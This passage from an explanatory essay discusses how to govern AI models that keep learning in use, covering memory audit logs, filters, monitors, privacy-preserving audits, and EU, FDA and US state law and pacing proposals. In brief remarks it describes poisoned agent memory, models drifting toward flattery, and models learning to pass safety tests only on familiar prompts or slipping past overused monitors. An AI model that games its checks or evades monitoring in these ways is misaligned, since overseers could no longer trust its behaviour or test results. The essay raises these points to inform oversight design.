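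Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a more detailed history for developers who build agents on Claude. Every change to a memory is saved as a separate version, and when an agent makes the change, the log identifies the session. A developer can restore an old version by copying its text back, or remove private text from the history while keeping the record of who changed what. Developers can also make a shared store read-only, so that the file system blocks the agent from writing there even if someone tricks it into trying.

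Anthropic may delete older versions from the history after 30 days unless the developer exports them, and a poisoned note could take longer than that to cause visible harm. One store can hold 10,000 memories, and a person reading one every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to read them all. Auditors will mostly have to read samples and recent changes, or rely on another model to choose what they read.

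### Stable parts and repeated safety training

A company could keep part of the system fixed and let only the rest learn. The Oxford essay suggests putting safety behaviour in stable components and learning in "plastic" ones. Adapters already allow something similar, because removing an adapter restores the tested model exactly. While the adapter is in use, though, both parts influence every reply, and even very small adapters have caused emergent misalignment.

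Putting the stable part outside the model is safer. A separate filter that never trains on users' reactions can keep blocking requests about biological weapons even after the model stops refusing them. Anthropic already uses extra safeguards to separate Claude Fable 5 from the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Filters add some delay, block some harmless requests, and are poorly suited to catching flattery, which looks like ordinary conversation.

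Permissions need the same kind of separation. In Irregular's experiment, an agent could both retrain a shared model and deploy it. The deployment software could instead accept only checkpoints that had passed the gate, and the agent could be denied access to the gate's tests and results.

A short round of safety training before each release restores the developer's last-mover advantage. It could use the replay methods that worked in experiments on drift. One round takes little compute, but nobody knows what 1,750 rounds would do. The model might memorise the examples, refuse too much, or learn to behave well only on prompts that resemble them. The gate therefore has to run after this training and use different prompts, or it may only confirm that the model has retained the latest training examples.

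### Rules for rewards and monitors

A company could forbid any update rewarded only by users' approval or by engagement, such as how long they stay. Approval would count only alongside evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion at the time. For code, that evidence might be that the program passes its tests and the edit is still there a week later.

The rule would be easy to evade, because a company could give approval 99% of the weight and still claim it wasn't the only reward. Small weights also have effects. Meta's chatbot changed noticeably when predicted hearts had a weight of only 0.1. A stronger rule would let approval count only if a reply first passed an independent check of its accuracy and honesty.

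Another option is to ignore praise but still learn from complaints, because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also complain when a model tells them something unwelcome, so the model could still learn to avoid disagreement. There is often no independent evidence that personal advice worked, so a ban would leave a company with much less to learn from. The company would also give up a reward that probably brings in money.

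The company should also protect its monitors from training by keeping their scores out of both the reward and the selection of training examples. Williams and colleagues' filter failed when it was used for that selection.

Even without these links, rejecting versions that a monitor flags gradually selects for versions whose faults it misses. A company could reduce this problem by using one monitor for daily decisions and reserving another, with its own test prompts, for occasional checks by a separate team. Feng and colleagues similarly mention setting some data aside for repeated testing. The reserved monitor stays useful longer because it influences fewer decisions, but it finds faults later. The team must recalibrate it as the system changes, and every time the company acts on a result, a little information about the monitor reaches the people training the model.

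### Private learning

These practices are hardest to apply when each user has separate weights. If ten million people each had an adapter that learned only from them, putting every adapter through the 2,300-prompt gate would take 23 billion replies per round. Testing a random sample of 1,000 adapters would show roughly how common a fault was, but would leave nearly all the faulty adapters in use.

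Users don't share one version of the model, so one user can't confirm another's complaint and a small trial can't represent everyone. But every adapter modifies the same base model, so the company can still use that model as a fixed reference. It could compare each adapter's responses with the base model's on a few hundred prompts and run more thorough tests on the adapters that differ most. This would miss any adapter with a small but dangerous change.

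To find out why an adapter changed, someone would probably have to read what its user said. Privacy rules already make ordinary faults harder to find. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic has since required more access to users' data for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from 9 June 2026 organisations could no longer use Mythos-class models under agreements that barred Anthropic from keeping any data. The company now keeps prompts and replies for 30 days, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work.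 By default no employee can read the data, and whenever a reviewer gains access, the company records it in a log that reviewers can't alter.

Slow drift is also visible only across many conversations, so the same argument supports keeping data to audit learning. But 30 days of data is too little to reconstruct a change that took six months, and keeping data longer would put more private information at risk.

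Auditors can learn some things without reading conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For each team, Claude read about 250,000 conversations and answered the researchers' questions about them. The researchers received only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, and the software dropped any group that was too small. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

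The same protections would hide much of what auditors of private learning need to find. If a fault occurred in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 cases, and software that dropped groups smaller than 50 would hide them all from auditors. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare faults. Each study also draws its own random sample, so it can't follow one person's assistant over time. The pilot left out business customers and programmers who use Claude through Anthropic's API.

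A company could instead send standard test prompts to each private model, grade the replies automatically where the model runs, and report only the score, so nobody would have to read the user's conversations. However, the most worrying manipulation depends on what a model has learned about its user, and standard prompts may not trigger it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend reporting channels like those used for side effects of approved drugs. Reports from many users could reveal a pattern that no individual would notice, but people whose beliefs a model has distorted are unlikely to report it.

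### What waiting costs

How far a delay sets a company back depends on what it delays. If it trains as often as before but holds each version for three days before release, users get every improvement three days late. If live training makes a product 2% better each month, that lag leaves it about 0.2% behind a rival that doesn't wait, which few customers would notice.

Training less often would probably slow Composer's improvement, because Jackson and colleagues need fresh reactions for each round. They haven't published how much Composer gains per round, so outsiders can't estimate the size of this loss. A company may find even a small disadvantage hard to accept if customers choose products by benchmark scores and its rivals don't train less often too. This is an argument for legal duties that apply to every company.

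Waiting does the most harm when the version in use is already faulty, so the required wait should depend on the type of repair. Restoring a version that has already passed its tests and served users safely needs no wait. Changing the model's instructions, as OpenAI first did with GPT-4o, is also fast and easy to reverse, but new instructions still need testing. The length limit that Anthropic withdrew was meant to fix the model's wordiness, but it made the model worse at coding.

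A newly trained fix carries more risk because nobody has seen how the new weights behave in use. An emergency rule could let such a fix skip the wait if it passes the gate, then withdraw it automatically after a few days unless it also passes the normal process. Engineers under pressure to ship will be tempted to call ordinary updates emergencies, so someone outside the team should have to approve each exception.

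## Law and responsibility for systems that keep changing

A law could make every company wait or test, so that no company loses customers by doing so alone. But a legal duty needs a trigger, such as a sale or a release. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, rules in the EU, the UK and the US are mostly written as if developing a system can be separated from deploying it. A system that learns in use is being developed and deployed at the same time. Some laws allow for this, mainly those on medical software and on what the EU calls high-risk uses.

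### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or set prices for life and health insurance. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must assess it against the Act's requirements before selling it. A "substantial modification" after the sale requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

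Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the provider of a health insurance tool documents that it will retrain the tool every week on new claims, and that the tool's error rate for any ethnic group will stay within two percentage points of the average. The tool is still within this plan if the largest gap is 1.5 points after 30 weeks, but if the gap reaches 3 points, it is outside the plan and probably no longer complies, so it needs a new assessment.

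The definition refers to a single change and gives no rule for many small ones. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring high-risk systems to stay accurate throughout their lifecycle and providers to monitor them after sale. Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

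These duties may not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because it bans conduct, it still applies when a model's weights change. But it is unclear whether a technique that a model learned from users' ratings is "purposefully" manipulative, and ordinary flattery would rarely cause enough harm to be banned.

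Most chatbots and coding assistants are not high-risk systems. The models behind them come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025 and which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat further training by the same company as part of the same model's life, so retraining every five hours doesn't create 1,750 new models a year. The provider's duties continue for as long as the model exists.

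If a different company retrains a model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model once it has used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If each round of retraining uses 0.01% of the original computation, no single round comes close to that threshold. If the rounds are counted together, the company would reach it after about 3,300 rounds, or just under two years at one round every five hours. Either way, computation is a poor measure of danger, since ten training examples were enough to remove every refusal from one small model.

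### Medical software with approved future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in approving changes before they happen. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. According to the FDA's guidance on AI, a plan has three parts:

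- A description of the planned changes, which should be few and specific enough to test.
- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the program still finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs and clears at least 85% of healthy patients. The manufacturer could then release a version that scored 92% and 86%, but not one that found only 88% of collapsed lungs. To make the program detect pneumonia as well, the manufacturer would have to submit a new application.

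Because the marks are fixed, a series of small declines can't take the program below them. The 2022 law also prevents a decline from spreading between products. A competitor seeking clearance by showing its device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version changed under the plan.

This approach would be harder to use for a chatbot, because personal advice often has no right answer to test against and a model can learn things nobody planned from users' reactions. A plan for Composer would therefore need both targets for what should improve and limits on what must not change, such as the share of insecure code.

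The Oxford essay suggests that regulators certify such systems continuously and that each report state how long its results remain valid. A certificate might lapse after 90 days or 500 updates, whichever came first. At one update every five hours, 500 updates would take about 104 days, so the 90-day limit would apply. The company could keep updating the system between certifications, but people would have to examine it thoroughly four times a year, about as often as under quarterly releases. Auditors would need lasting access to the weights and to the training data, including users' conversations, and the regulator would need enough skilled staff to use that access.

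### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so small updates add up. Suppose a model took $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train and each update uses $10^{21}$. With one update every five hours, the model would reach the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months, and the next update would take it over the threshold even if that update changed almost nothing.

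A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could set a limit on total change since the last reported version, so that frequent updates would eventually trigger a report, but if it judged each update separately, the updates might never trigger one.

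Other duties don't depend on versions. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must review their frameworks every year. But the law is about catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, so it would not cover a model that gradually learned to flatter its users.

Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, including in how it treats modified models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Letting companies decide what counts as a substantial change fits that pattern.

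| Rules | What triggers a new duty | Effect of a small update every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | No new assessment if the change is within the plan |
| EU, a company's own general-purpose model | Existing duties continue throughout the model's life | Still the same model |
| EU, another company's general-purpose model | Retraining with over a third of the original computation | None, unless the rounds count together |
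| FDA | A significant change outside the approved plan | None if the update passes the plan's tests |
| California and New York | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Depends on how the developer defines a substantial change |

### Knowledge without control

All these rules place most duties on companies that build or sell AI. This makes sense at present because the people who know most about a model also decide what it can do. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that if users drove a model's learning, developers would keep their expertise but lose some control over how the model develops. That control would pass to users, almost none of whom could test the model or understand the risks.

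Continual learning could weaken two common approaches to regulation. One bases rules on the amount of computation used to train a model, as a rough measure of what the model can do. That measure becomes less reliable if the model gains abilities while in use. The other approach, which some lawyers prefer, is to regulate the company as a whole, including how it manages risk. Wilf-Townsend thinks this could also become less effective, because it focuses on the company's conduct during development, and important changes would come later.

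How much control shifts away from the developer depends on where the learning takes place. Cursor keeps the knowledge and the control because it chooses the reward for its Composer model and decides which versions to release. The argument that control shifts is much stronger for an assistant with separate weights for each user, and strongest if those weights are on the user's own computer.

### Three parties and one discriminatory tool

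Wilf-Townsend illustrates the problem with an insurance agent. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it as a specialised tool. The tool learns from an agent's work and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, although the agent never intended this.

The agent's corrections could teach the tool to discriminate. Suppose the agent often raises the tool's quotes for people from certain neighbourhoods because those clients have taken up more time. The tool learns to quote higher prices there. If most people in those neighbourhoods belong to one ethnic group, the tool now charges that group more, even though nobody mentioned race.

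There is a case for holding the insurance agent liable, because the agent's behaviour caused the change in the model and the agent earns money from the quotes. Insurance agents also have professional duties and might notice a pattern among their clients. But this agent can't inspect the model's weights and sees one quote at a time. An agent may also be unable to pay for the harm, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would not help the clients much. The case for holding users liable is far stronger when they deliberately train a model to break the law.

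The software company chose to sell to an industry with well-known risks of discrimination and to have the tool learn from agents' corrections. It can also compare the tool's behaviour across all its customers. In its defence, it may know little about how the developer's safeguards work or how easily further training can undo them.

The developer knows the most about the model and can probably afford to pay damages. It also decided whether to allow further training, and could have restricted which behaviours that training could change. But its safeguards worked when it delivered the model, and it can't anticipate every industry that will use it. If courts held the developer responsible for everything customers later taught the model, it might forbid useful customisation or charge much more for it.

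One way to assign liability is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose 500 agents use the tool. The software company could spend $50,000 designing a test with pairs of fictional applicants who differ only in where they live. Running it every month on each agent's copy might cost $10 per run, or $60,000 a year for all 500 copies, bringing the first-year total to $110,000. If each agent had to commission a test for $5,000, the total would be $2.5 million. On these figures, the software company should carry most of the liability. The answer would change if the underlying model's developer had altered the model or concealed a weakness in it. A court would need records of the updates to tell these cases apart.

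Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data but not discrimination, so the agent's clients would have to rely on other laws.

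*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give injured people a defendant who could pay damages, but it would place responsibility on developers, whom Wilf-Townsend expects to lose control.

Liability applies after harm has occurred, and Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure for supervision as well. Regulators might monitor each user's copy of the model, which would raise serious privacy problems, or control how developers let their models change. The second option is easier to enforce because there are far fewer developers than users.

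### Proposals to impose a delay

In late 2026, American politicians and AI executives began to propose legal limits on the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models. A government agency could lengthen it. The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

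Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

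That assumption matters for continual learning because Cursor's cycle would be impossible if every version had to wait 60 days before it could help improve the next. At one update every five hours, Composer could otherwise be updated 288 times in that period. But Amodei's proposal applies only to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would not cover an ordinary update. It also limits how a company may use a new model in research, and would not stop the company from releasing that model to the public immediately.

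Small improvements could still add up to a large one. If each update raised a model's score on some measure of ability by 0.5%, 200 updates would multiply the score by about 2.7 ($1.005^{200} \approx 2.7$), and on a five-hour cycle they would take about six weeks. An agency enforcing the wait would therefore need to compare each update with a fixed reference version, as an update gate does.

The SAFE AI Act draft is broader. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office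 of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the bill sets a minimum that states could exceed and includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

A limit on capability growth would not catch most of the drift that ordinary use can cause, because a model can become more flattering or refuse fewer dangerous requests without becoming more capable. CAISI could perhaps use its power over inputs to limit how often companies retrain on users' reactions, but that isn't what the power is for. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed. Both proposals fit that definition and are aimed at a sudden jump in ability.

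Two other bills would affect small updates only if each update counted as a release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Approving every Composer checkpoint separately would take about five decisions a day. A workable licence would have to cover a range of future changes, as the FDA's plans do.

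### Objections to legal delay

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (The Patriot Post, 2026) raises the question of who would benefit most from the rules that Amodei proposes. The usual worry is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If outside evaluators and risk assessments cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million.

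David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a version of this objection to an earlier bill that Anthropic drafted. He argued that the bill's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Legislators can reduce the problem by adding a revenue test, as California did for its heaviest duties.

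Some safety advocates had the opposite complaint about the same bill. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Capture can therefore produce rules that are too weak as well as rules that burden competitors.

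The objection is less convincing against the waiting period itself. Waiting most disadvantages the company with the strongest new model, because that company gives up the most valuable research help. A waiting period could still protect today's leaders if smaller companies had to wait as soon as they caught up. Amodei's stake in the outcome is a good reason to examine the details of any bill, but it doesn't show that waiting is useless.

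Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks also told the leading companies they could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that this is possible, but it also shows the limits of acting alone, because the company chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants for everyone.

Other critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström supposes, six full waits would add only 84 days. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states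 might then build powerful AI first.

Legislation is slow too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. In that time, a model updated every five hours would change about 2,600 times.
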